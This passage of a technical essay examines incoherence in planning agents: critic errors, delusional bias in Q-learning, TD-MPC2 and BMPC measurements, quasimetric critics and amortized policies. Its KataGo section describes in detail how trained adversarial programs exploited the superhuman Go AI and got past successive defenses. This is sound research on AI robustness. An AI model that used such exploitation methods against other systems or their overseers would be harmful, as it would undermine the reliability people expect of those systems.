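A critic can be wrong without being inconsistent. Suppose both doors give a reward of 1, but the robot's reward predictor has been trained to predict 1.2 for B. The Bellman-consistent values are then 1.2 for B and $-0.05 + 0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.03$ for A. From A, the robot switches to B, leaves, and gets 1 instead of 1.2. It loses a little, but its choice was the best one given its predictions, and it doesn't switch back. To fix this error, the robot needs to learn door B's actual reward.

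The robot in the money pump is inconsistent as well as mistaken, even if we count the critic's value of 1.2 as a prediction. Its world model and reward function imply that no course of action from either door is worth more than 1, but its critic values both doors at 1.2, so its predictions can't all be true. An observer can find this contradiction without knowing anything about the building that the robot doesn't, which is Gustafsson's condition for a fair money pump.

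The test is less reliable without discounting. If $\gamma = 1$ and switching has no penalty, a critic that assigns both doors a value of 1.2 satisfies the Bellman equation, since the larger of 1 and 1.2 is 1.2. The robot can then go back and forth forever with no Bellman error to reveal the problem. Even a small penalty for each switch removes this false solution.

### Values that depend on incompatible choices

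Engineers often train critics by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. In the method called Q-learning, the critic assigns a value $Q(s,a)$ to each action in each state. After every step, training moves this value toward

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This works well if the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A network reuses the same parameters for many states, so raising one value may lower another.

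*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes a fault in this procedure called delusional bias. Each update assumes that the robot will take the best action in the next state, but doesn't check whether any setting of the critic's parameters would make the robot take both that action and all those assumed in earlier updates. The critic can therefore learn values that depend on a combination of choices that no available policy can make.

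In their main example, a robot starts in the first of four rooms, and there is no discounting. It can go on from each room to the next, and going on from the fourth earns 2 and ends the task. It can also quit, which ends the task for nothing in every room but the first. Quitting in the first room earns 0.3 and has a one-in-ten chance of taking the robot to the fourth room instead of ending the task. The critic has only two adjustable numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

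| Room | Value of going on | Value of quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
| 2 | $0.8\,\theta_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | $-\theta_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | $-\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |

The robot takes whichever action has the higher value. Going on from every room would be worth 2, but the robot goes on from room 2 only if $\theta_1$ is positive and from room 3 only if $\theta_1$ is negative, so it can't go on from both. The best policy with this critic is to quit in room 1 and go on from room 4 if the robot gets there, which is worth $0.3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. The robot follows this policy when $\theta_1 = -2$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$.

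Q-learning doesn't find this policy. In the version that Lu and colleagues analyze, it settles near $\theta_1 = -0.235$ and $\theta_2 = 0.279$. In room 4, going on then has a value of 0.235 and quitting 0.279, so the robot quits there as well, and its policy is worth only 0.3. While $\theta_1$ is negative, going on from room 3 has a positive value, so training raises the value of going on from room 2 by raising $\theta_1$. But a higher $\theta_1$ lowers the value of going on from room 3, which the update relied on. The reward in room 4 meanwhile pushes $\theta_1$ toward $-2$, and training settles on a value in between. When the researchers left out the updates that relied on incompatible choices, Q-learning found the policy worth 0.5.

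Strotz's shortsighted planner had a similar problem, since its plans relied on later choices it wasn't going to make. Its plans failed because the way it weighed the future changed over time. Here the cause is the limited range of policies that the critic can express. Lu and colleagues argue that larger networks don't solve the problem, because any network of fixed size has some sets of choices it can't make together. A larger network would presumably run into fewer of these conflicts on a given task.

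Delusional bias may also explain why engineers sometimes get better results by training with the wrong discount factor. Lu and colleagues construct a case in which the aim is to maximize undiscounted reward, but an agent trained to maximize only the next reward does better than one trained on the actual objective.

Planning can undo some of the damage. Suppose the robot has an accurate world model. If it looks one step ahead in room 4, it compares an immediate reward of 2 with no reward, so it goes on, and its policy is worth 0.5 again. If it looks four steps ahead from room 1, it finds the plan worth 2. The planner can choose sequences of actions that the critic alone could never produce.

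Lu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to store each value with a record of the choices it depends on and discard values whose records conflict. They prove that this finds the best available policy, but their method needs a table of all the states. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, adapt the idea to deep networks. If an earlier update assumed that the robot would take action $a$ in state $s$, they add a penalty to the training objective whenever the critic now prefers something else:

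$$\sum_{a'} \max\bigl(0,\; Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\bigr).$$

They also train several critics, each relying on different assumptions, and keep the promising ones. These methods improved scores on various Atari games, in some cases dramatically, which suggests that delusional bias affects real systems as well as constructed examples.

### Accurate only where the robot has been

A critic can mislead a robot even if training never uses the critic's own estimates as targets. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, study a procedure that alternates between two steps. First the critic learns the true value of the states that the current policy visits, and then the robot adopts the policy that looks best according to the critic.

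Suppose the robot can take a left corridor through room B and then D, or a right corridor through C and then E. The true value of each room, counting the rewards still to come, is 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E, so the right corridor is better by 2. The critic doesn't distinguish B from E or C from D, so it gives both rooms in each pair the same value.

| Corridor used during training | Critic's value for B | Critic's value for C | Next choice |
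|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Right | 3 | 2 | Left |

When the robot uses the left corridor, the critic learns that D is worth 1 and gives C the same value, so the right corridor then looks better. When the robot uses the right corridor, the critic learns that E is worth 3 and gives B the same value, so the left corridor looks better. The robot changes corridors after every round of training, even though the critic's values for the rooms the robot has just visited are always exactly right.

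The outcome is worse if D is really worth $-1$, because the left corridor then looks better after either kind of training. The robot settles on it permanently and collects 0 instead of 2. Young and Sutton emphasize that the critic could represent the values along the right corridor perfectly. The robot fails because training makes the critic accurate for the states the robot visits, but the robot's next decision also depends on states it rarely or never visits.

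### Errors in TD-MPC2

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured how far TD-MPC2's critic overestimates rewards on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Numbers needed to specify an action | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

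The researchers calculated the true value by averaging the discounted reward of TD-MPC2's learned policy over 100 runs without the planner. Part of the gap may come from leaving out the planner, which usually collects more reward than the policy does alone.

Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The planner chooses the actions during training, so the data records the results of its choices, but the critic has to estimate the return the policy would get. If the critic overestimates the value of an action that the policy favors and the planner avoids, training produces no data to correct the estimate.

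They illustrate this with a small network of states that has two endings, one of which the critic overvalues. A planner that looks one step ahead always reaches the ending worth 10 when it starts on the left. It never visits the overvalued ending, so the critic's estimate stays too high. When the same planner starts on the right, that estimate leads it to the worse ending. A robot without a planner would have gone straight to the overvalued ending and corrected the critic. Good planning can thus prevent the kind of learning that limited the robot's loss at the two doors.

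The researchers argue that the problem reinforces itself as training continues. Errors in the critic can widen the gap between what the planner does and what the policy would do, which leaves even less data about the actions the policy favors.

They also explain why TD-MPC2 nevertheless does well on many tasks. Let $\xi$ be the largest difference between the critic and $V^*$, and suppose that the world model is perfect and the planner always finds the best plan. A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead then loses at most

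$$\frac{2\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}\,\xi$$

compared with the best possible behavior. With a discount factor of 0.9, the number multiplying $\xi$ is 18 for one step, 5.4 for three, 2.9 for five and 1.1 for ten. At the two doors, where $\xi$ was 0.2, the limit for a one-step planner is 3.6. The robot's actual loss was 1.5, the difference between 1 and $-0.5$.

Lin and colleagues' main theorem uses the critic's error about the current policy instead of its distance from $V^*$. This introduces a further factor of $(1+\gamma^2)/(1-\gamma)^2$. For the three steps that TD-MPC2 plans, again with a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier rises to about 974. The guarantee is too loose to predict how well any particular robot will do, but it does confirm that critic errors matter less as the horizon gets longer.

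To reduce the mismatch, the researchers added a training term that keeps the policy close to actions the planner has taken. The overestimates shrank on all four tasks, and the average score on a set of 14 humanoid tasks more than doubled. On seven other dog and humanoid tasks, the average gain was slight.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, later repeated the test on a simulated running dog. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated rewards early in training, though by less than Lin and colleagues had found on their harder tasks, and underestimated them by the end. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the cause may be more complex than a steady tendency to overestimate.

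Runs with larger critic errors also earned less reward. The rank correlation, which would be $-1$ if reward always fell as critic error rose, was $-0.74$ when the policy acted alone and $-0.66$ when a sampling planner chose the actions. These figures come from BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns by imitating the planner. The weaker correlation with the planner fits the idea that planning makes a robot less dependent on its critic, though neither correlation proves that critic errors caused the low rewards.

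Disagreement among critics predicted low reward even better. BMPC had five critics in this test, and the more their estimates varied, the less reward the robot received, with correlations of $-0.93$ for the policy alone and $-0.88$ with the planner. Spieler and Behnke's own planner subtracts a penalty for disagreement from each plan's score. But when they added the penalty to TD-MPC2's original planner, average performance fell on all three sets of tasks. On a task where a humanoid reaches for a point, the score dropped from 5,037 to 399. As with variance penalties, the planner was no longer maximizing expected reward alone.

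These percentages compare the critic with what actually happened, so they don't show how often TD-MPC2 is incoherent. A test for incoherence would compare the critic with the system's own world model and predicted rewards. Even a large error can be harmless. If the critic adds the same amount to the value of every state a plan could end in, all the plans' scores rise equally and the planner makes the same choice. The error at the two doors mattered because it raised the score for switching but not the score for leaving.

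### When the critic is a distance

Some planners score a plan by the distance between its predicted endpoint and the goal, so that distance serves as the critic. It may be a poor estimate of how much work remains.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that the distance approximates the cost of reaching the goal. They charge 1 for every step before the robot arrives and define

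$$V(s,g) = -\lVert E(s) - E(g) \rVert,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $g$ is the goal. Training then moves $V(s,g)$ toward $-1 + \gamma V(s',g)$, so it enforces the Bellman equation on the distances themselves. It counts some errors more than others so that the values reflect the best behavior in the data and not the average. The researchers compared this with an encoder trained mainly to make its future encodings predictable, and also tried a distance that can differ between the two directions. The table gives success rates in percent for crossing a room with a wall and a door, and for a maze.

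| How the encoder learned its distances | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| From prediction | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| From the Bellman equation | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| From the Bellman equation, with a distance that can differ by direction | 71 | 96 | 63 |

The version with a directional distance did best on all three tasks, but the simpler version did worse than the prediction-trained encoder in the maze. Destrade and colleagues infer from the imperfect results that the learned values are inaccurate, especially for states far from the goal. Training includes few examples of distant pairs. Discounting also makes distant states hard to tell apart. With a discount factor of 0.9, being two steps from the goal instead of one adds 0.9 to the cost, but being 51 steps away instead of 50 adds only 0.005. (The researchers used a factor closer to 1, which makes this effect weaker.)

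A bad distance and a bad prediction can lead to the same failure. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, found a way to separate them in a task where a simulated arm moves a cube. They took runs in which LeWorldModel had failed and restored the simulator to the moment of the decision. Then they carried out another plan that the planner had considered during its search. In one case the costs were as follows:

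| | Original plan, which failed | Other plan, which succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the predicted result | 2.87 | 55.00 |
| Cost of the actual result | 227.16 | 81.32 |

The error in this case came from the world model, which predicted that the failed plan would end almost exactly at the goal. When the system encoded the actual results, it ranked the two plans correctly, so the encoder and the distance did not cause the error. The planner chose reasonably given a false prediction, and it was not incoherent.

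In a second case, the original plan left the cube 10 centimeters from the goal and the other plan left it 1.49 centimeters away. This time the encodings of the *actual* results ranked the plans wrongly. The designers had set the planner to minimize the distance between encodings, and that distance was 207.37 for the failure and 345.24 for the success. The objective was therefore wrong, because even a perfect world model would have led the planner to prefer the failure.

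A third case is harder to classify. LeWorldModel failed after the researchers changed only the appearance of the images, leaving the arm, the cube and the goal where they were. When they restored the original appearance for the first planning call, the same run succeeded. To a person, the robot seems to choose inconsistently in identical situations, but its encoder encodes the two images differently, so the planner is solving two different problems. Whether this counts as incoherence depends on which situations we treat as the same, which the theorems also leave open.

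Zeng and colleagues caution that their cases don't isolate a single cause inside the model. The planner also builds its final plan from a group of good ones instead of executing the one it scored best. But the faults extended beyond a few runs. In a broader test on the same task, LeWorldModel's encoder failed to put the physically closer of two states nearer in 45.5% of comparisons, when random guessing would fail in about 50%. With extra training objectives that used the true positions of objects, the failure rate fell to 32.8%, and success at the task rose from 69.7% to 81.7%. Leaving out one of the new objectives lowered the failure rate further, to 28.9%, but also lowered success to 79.3%.

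### Building consistency into the critic

Designers can make some inconsistencies impossible by restricting what the critic can represent. Suppose the lowest cost a robot can achieve is 4 from the lobby to the elevators and 6 from the elevators to the ward. The lowest cost from the lobby to the ward then can't be more than 10, because the robot can go by way of the elevators. An ordinary network could still estimate that cost at 20.

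Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, use networks that can't make this mistake. Whatever their parameters, these networks compute a quasimetric, which is a function $d$ that is never negative and satisfies

$$d(x,x) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z).$$

The second condition is the triangle inequality. A quasimetric is a distance that satisfies this inequality but can differ between the two directions, which suits a robot that uses more charge going up a ramp than coming down. The lowest costs of getting from one state to another always form a quasimetric. Standard training with the Bellman equation enforces the triangle inequality only for the current state, the next state and the goal.

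Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that any quasimetric gives the lowest costs in some possible environment. A critic of this kind is therefore always coherent in the sense that all its estimates would be right in some environment, though perhaps not in the hospital. *NFTR* (2026) relies on the same distinction, using a network whose distances obey the triangle inequality even before training, whether or not they are accurate.

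The triangle inequality alone doesn't prevent the money pump. Suppose there is no discounting, leaving through either door costs 1, and switching doors costs 0.05. The critic puts the two doors 0.05 apart and each 0.9 from the outside. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, since $0.9 \le 0.05 + 0.9$. But the planner scores switching at $0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95$ and leaving at 1, and it picks the lower cost, so the robot switches forever.

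Wang and colleagues' training method corrects these distances by pushing all states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance between neighboring states from exceeding the cost of moving between them. By the triangle inequality, no distance can then exceed the cost of any route made up of such moves, a limit that *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) also uses. Wang and colleagues compare the training to pulling on two objects joined by several chains, which can move apart only until the shortest chain is tight. At the doors, the distance to the outside rises from 0.9 to 1, and the robot leaves. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method recovers the lowest costs exactly.

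On a set of simulated mazes, it improved on the best competing method by more than 37%. According to Wang and colleagues, simply putting a quasimetric network into Q-learning may help only a little, because Q-learning has to represent the values of imperfect policies during training, and those values need not form a quasimetric. Some parts of Bellman consistency may also still depend on training. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a training objective to make a state's value equal the value of its best action, because the network doesn't guarantee this. The researchers found that the simplest version of this objective could drive all the encodings to zero, which makes the distances consistent but useless.

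Chance is a more serious problem, because Wang and colleagues derive their method for environments where each action has only one possible result. Suppose an elevator has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in any given minute, while the ramp always takes 5 minutes. The data includes trips in which the robot got upstairs in 1 minute, so the method limits the distance from the lobby to the upper floor to 1. The planner then estimates $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ minutes for waiting and 5 for the ramp, so the robot waits. Each minute the elevator doesn't arrive, the robot decides to wait again. According to its own world model, waiting takes 10 minutes on average, so it should have taken the ramp.

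## What inconsistencies does an amortized policy introduce, and can they be exploited?

A planner with a faulty critic still compares several plans before choosing one. An amortized policy chooses without comparing plans, so its choices fit the cost function only as far as training has made them fit.

### Copying a planner

Researchers distinguish direct optimization from amortized optimization. In direct optimization, a system searches for the best answer when it needs one. In amortized optimization, engineers first collect many problems with their solutions and train a network to predict the solution from the problem. Collecting the solutions takes a lot of work, but each later answer takes little, so the initial work is spread over many uses.

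Let $J(s,a)$ be the lowest cost that a robot's planner predicts if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The two methods then solve different problems:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct:} \quad & a^*(s) = \arg\min_a J(s,a), \\
\text{amortized:} \quad & \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\, a^*(s))\,].
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is a policy with parameters $\theta$, $D$ is the set of training states, and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the planner's. The cost function affects the policy only through the planner's solutions. A robot that drives 10 centimeters too far from a wall gets the same training penalty as one that drives 10 centimeters too close, even if only the second scrapes the wall.

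When engineers change a weight in the cost function, the planner uses the new weight in its next decision, but the policy, like LeCun's reactive mode, behaves as before until someone trains it on new solutions. Extra time to decide helps only the planner, which can use it to examine more plans.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how to train a policy to copy a planner. Its system, BMPC, is the variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns by imitation, whereas TD-MPC2 itself trains its policy to pick actions that the critic rates highly. In BMPC, the planner's search and the policy each produce a normal distribution over actions. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

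The policy then supplies some of the candidate plans for the next search. A better policy leads to better plans, which become training examples for the policy. Old examples become outdated as the planner improves, but making a new plan for every example at every update would take too long. At every tenth update, BMPC makes new plans for 20 stored examples, about 0.8% of the examples it trains on, and stores the results.

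### Steering between left and right

Suppose someone has left a bed in the middle of a corridor. The hospital robot's planner finds that passing a meter to the left and passing a meter to the right both cost 1, while hitting the bed costs 100. It goes left half the time and right half the time. Engineers train a policy to output one position $m$, and they penalize the squared distance from the planner's choice. The average penalty is

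$$\tfrac12(m+1)^2 + \tfrac12(m-1)^2 = m^2 + 1,$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. The policy drives into the bed.

A world model that averages its predictions can also send a robot into an obstacle, but in that case the planner relies on a false prediction. In this corridor, the world model and the cost function are both right. If an engineer runs the planner on the policy's action, it returns a cost of 100, compared with 1 for going to either side. The robot has residual incoherence that better information about the corridor wouldn't remove.

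A policy like BMPC's could have the same trouble, because a normal distribution has only one peak. Suppose the planner's distributions center on $-1$ in half the examples and on $1$ in the other half, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The normal distribution with the smallest average divergence from these has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. About 38% of the actions drawn from it land within half a meter of the bed's center. (BMPC's training objective has an extra term that would change this figure slightly.)

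A policy that gives separate probabilities to left and right can avoid the average. But if it picks a side at random again at every step, it may swerve left and right until it reaches the bed. Engineers could solve both problems by making the planner always pass on the left when the two sides score equally. They could also let the policy only propose plans, which the planner would score, rejecting the one that hits the bed.

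### Two answers in the same state

Many systems use a planner when they have time and a policy when they don't, so their choices can depend on how long they have to decide. For example, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, on 10,000 puzzles. It solved 56.1% of them with its policy network alone and 95.6% when it ran 400 simulations per move. So in at least 39.5% of the puzzles, it chose different moves in the same position depending on whether it searched.

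Someone could exploit such a difference. Suppose the hospital has an east and a west charging dock, and driving between them uses 0.1 units of charge. The east dock is better by the robot's cost function, so the planner chooses it. The policy chooses the west dock because it learned from plans made before the hospital rearranged its wards. A prankster who alternately hurries the robot and gives it time to plan can make it drive back and forth all day, using 0.2 units per round trip, even though staying at the east dock would be better by the robot's own standards. The prankster only has to control how much time the robot gets, and doesn't need to know anything about the building that the robot doesn't.

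The robot is sometimes right to choose differently in a hurry. If a bed is rolling toward it and will hit it in two seconds, planning for three seconds is useless, and the robot does best to act on the policy. Any comparison of the policy with the planner should count the time planning takes. But that time doesn't justify the trips between the docks, because the robot could store the planner's decision and keep to it until something relevant changed.

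### The gap between policy and planner

Wang, Guo and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's planner with its policy on three simulated running tasks. The policy did about as well as the planner on the easiest task, which uses a simple two-legged body. On the humanoid and dog tasks, the policy did poorly while the planner still did well.

They also compared the score of the planner's final plan with the average score of the policy's proposals, using the system's own world model, predicted rewards and critic for both. The difference stayed small on the easy task and kept growing on the two hard ones. This is closer to a test for residual incoherence than comparing rewards is, because it holds the predictions and the objective fixed. Still, errors in the critic could make the difference look larger than it is.

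Spieler and Behnke later measured how much reward each system collected with its planner and with its policy alone:

| Task | TD-MPC2, planner | TD-MPC2, policy | BMPC, planner | BMPC, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link pendulum, swinging up | 595 | 551 | 587 | 564 |
| Dog, walking | 933 | 298 | 937 | 930 |
| Humanoid, walking | 899 | 142 | 917 | 930 |
| Average of eight DeepMind Control tasks | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
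| Humanoid with hands, in a maze | 169 | 111 | 349 | 121 |
| Average of eight HumanoidBench tasks | 761 | 224 | 769 | 428 |

Imitation almost closed the gap between policy and planner on the first set of tasks but not on HumanoidBench. The HumanoidBench average depends heavily on one reaching task with scores in the thousands. Without that task, BMPC's policy collected about 65% as much reward as its planner, compared with 23% for TD-MPC2, so imitation helped there too.

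The policy can outperform the planner. On eight tasks with a simulated robot arm, BMPC succeeded 83% of the time with its policy alone and 58% with its planner. With only three training runs per task, chance may explain part of the difference. But a planner chooses the actions that score best by its own predictions, so the policy can do better where those predictions are wrong.

Imitation seems to help mainly through the critic. Wang and colleagues found that using a policy that imitates the planner to guide TD-MPC2's search improved performance only when they also trained the critic to estimate that policy's rewards. Lin and colleagues had traced TD-MPC2's critic errors to the mismatch between planner and policy, which imitation reduces. On the seven hardest DeepMind Control tasks, BMPC needed about a quarter as many steps as TD-MPC2 to reach a good score.

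### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, use search to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these roughly 15 billion estimates. During a game, the network plays the move with the highest prediction, and neither it nor Stockfish does any searching.

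The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers also trained a small network to copy Stockfish's chosen moves, which solved 65.7% of puzzles, and another to predict the chances of winning, which solved 83.3%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position has one best move to copy but about 30 moves to evaluate.

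The network sometimes drew or even lost games that it had practically won. Stockfish reports how many moves a forced checkmate will take, but the researchers recorded every such move as a 100% chance of winning. They also sorted the chances of winning into 128 bands, so several strong moves could share the top band, and the network played somewhat at random among them. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. Because the network receives only the current position, not its earlier moves, it might also start a different winning plan on the next turn. These delays made games longer, which gave the network more chances to make a mistake.

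Each of these moves looks fine by itself because it keeps the win available, but a player who never does more than that never wins. Planners that score only the endpoint can put off reaching the goal for the same reason. Endless delay is also the false solution that the Bellman equation allows without discounting. Even a slight discount would have made mate in three better than mate in five. The fault was in the numbers the network learned from, so copying them more accurately wouldn't have fixed it.

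The researchers fixed this by using search again. When the network's top five moves all had predicted chances of winning above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest.

The strongest chess programs still use search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another network trained to play without search, but lists Stockfish 17, which searches, as the strongest program. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 on a list of computer players, and Leela Chess Zero, which also searches, was rated 3444. These ratings can't be compared with the Lichess rating of 2895 because the list uses a different scale.

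### Beating KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. Its objective is to win, and it knows the exact rules, so it has a perfect world model. It also has a tree search, a critic that estimates the chance of winning, and a policy trained to copy the search.

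Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo by having them play many games against a fixed copy of it. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but they couldn't read its parameters.

When KataGo played without search, the first adversary beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo used, the adversary's stray stones stopped KataGo from scoring territory it effectively controlled, so the adversary had more points. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

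They trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack also works without the rule about passing:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps, but not enough to make the program safe from exploitation.

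Neither adversary is good at Go, and human amateurs beat both. A Go expert on the research team studied the second adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, including one in which the program had a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary had lost all 50 of its games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% against it searching 100,000.

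Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense again after KataGo had trained with it for longer, and added two of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all three:

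| Defense | Positions searched per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's own, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to any adversary it had already trained against. The researchers then trained a separate adversary with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. This adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Humans see little difference between these variations, but a version of KataGo that had learned to handle one often failed against another.

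Ordinary playing strength is a poor guide to this kind of weakness in other games too. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game that researchers use to test AI. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, and search accounted for the advantage. The researchers attacked each agent only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

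### Does losing show incoherence?

The passing attack is a fairly clear example of incoherence. KataGo's policy passed, the adversary passed, and the adversary won under the rules. KataGo had those rules and could have checked the result of two passes almost immediately. Like the robot that hit the bed, it took an action that ranked below others under its own objective and world model.

The ring attack is harder to classify. KataGo has no cyclic preferences for the adversary to exploit. (The players form a cycle, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, but nobody's preferences are circular.) KataGo's moves make sense given its critic's estimates, which put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a losing game and often collapse only one move before the capture.

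The attack also fails Gustafsson's test for a fair money pump, because the adversary has information that KataGo lacks. KataGo's search assumes that its opponent plays as KataGo would, while the adversary has learned from thousands of games how KataGo plays and where its estimates fail. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could lose the same way if it had limited time to think.

On the other hand, the rules and the board determine whether the ring can escape, and KataGo has both. Its critic contradicts its world model, as the robot's critic did at the two doors. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the robot's contradiction, but KataGo often misses its own even after searching 10 million positions. If coherence means drawing every conclusion that follows from what one already has, KataGo and every human Go player are incoherent.

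A more useful test seems to be whether a system makes choices that it would reject after a little more calculation. By that test, the passing attack exploited an incoherent policy, and the ring attack mostly exploited an error. The distinction matters for repairs, since a simple rule completely stopped the passing attack, while years of work haven't reliably stopped the ring attack.

KataGo also bears on Yudkowsky's suggestion that humans won't be able to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine far more capable than they are. A novice can learn to see what is wrong with KataGo's ring, even though the program is far better at Go than any human. But professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until a trained adversary revealed it.

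### Does repeated imitation remove the inconsistencies?

If a policy copies its planner exactly in every state, and the planner can't find anything better when it starts from the policy's proposals, the two never disagree. If the critic also gives the policy's true value in the world model, the critic satisfies the Bellman equation, because no first action improves on the one the policy takes. Repeated imitation would then have removed these inconsistencies, and BMPC comes close to this on the DeepMind Control tasks.

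But a system learns only from the states it visits. KataGo's policy spent the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor learning to imitate the program's search, and the weakness remained. Tseng and colleagues think playing only against itself is a likely cause, since an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. Grace's force toward coherence depends on waste giving someone a reason to change the system, so a mistake that does no harm during training creates no such pressure.

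Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the mistakes of more capable systems look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like random blunders. They split a system's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the system's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

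Error-incoherence differs from residual incoherence. A robot that always parks two meters to the right of its dock has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. One that parks a meter to the left or right with equal probability has no bias and a variance of 1, so its error-incoherence is 1, although it parks closer to the dock. A robot that switches between two doors forever, in the same way on every run, has an error-incoherence of 0 even though it is caught in a money pump.

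One of their experiments deals directly with copying an optimizer. They wrote a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 (x-b)^{\top} A\,(x-b),$$

where $b$ is the lowest point and the matrix $A$ makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. Then they trained transformers of different sizes, the type of network behind language models, to predict the program's next step from the current point, with all numbers written as digits. In training, every example started from a point the program had actually reached. In the test, the networks had to continue from wherever their own earlier steps had taken them.

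Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and both bias and variance fell. But bias fell faster, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. For example, if bias squared falls from 8 to 1 while variance falls from 2 to 1, the total error drops from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it through a long series of steps. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of steps in all the networks.

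This is mostly encouraging for an amortized policy. Larger networks made smaller mistakes, although the remaining mistakes were less systematic. These networks also acted alone, whereas a planner that observes the world and replans can correct a bad step before the next one builds on it. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to the same science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. They note that this is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt and try again. But a robot with a good world model can make its attempts in simulation first.

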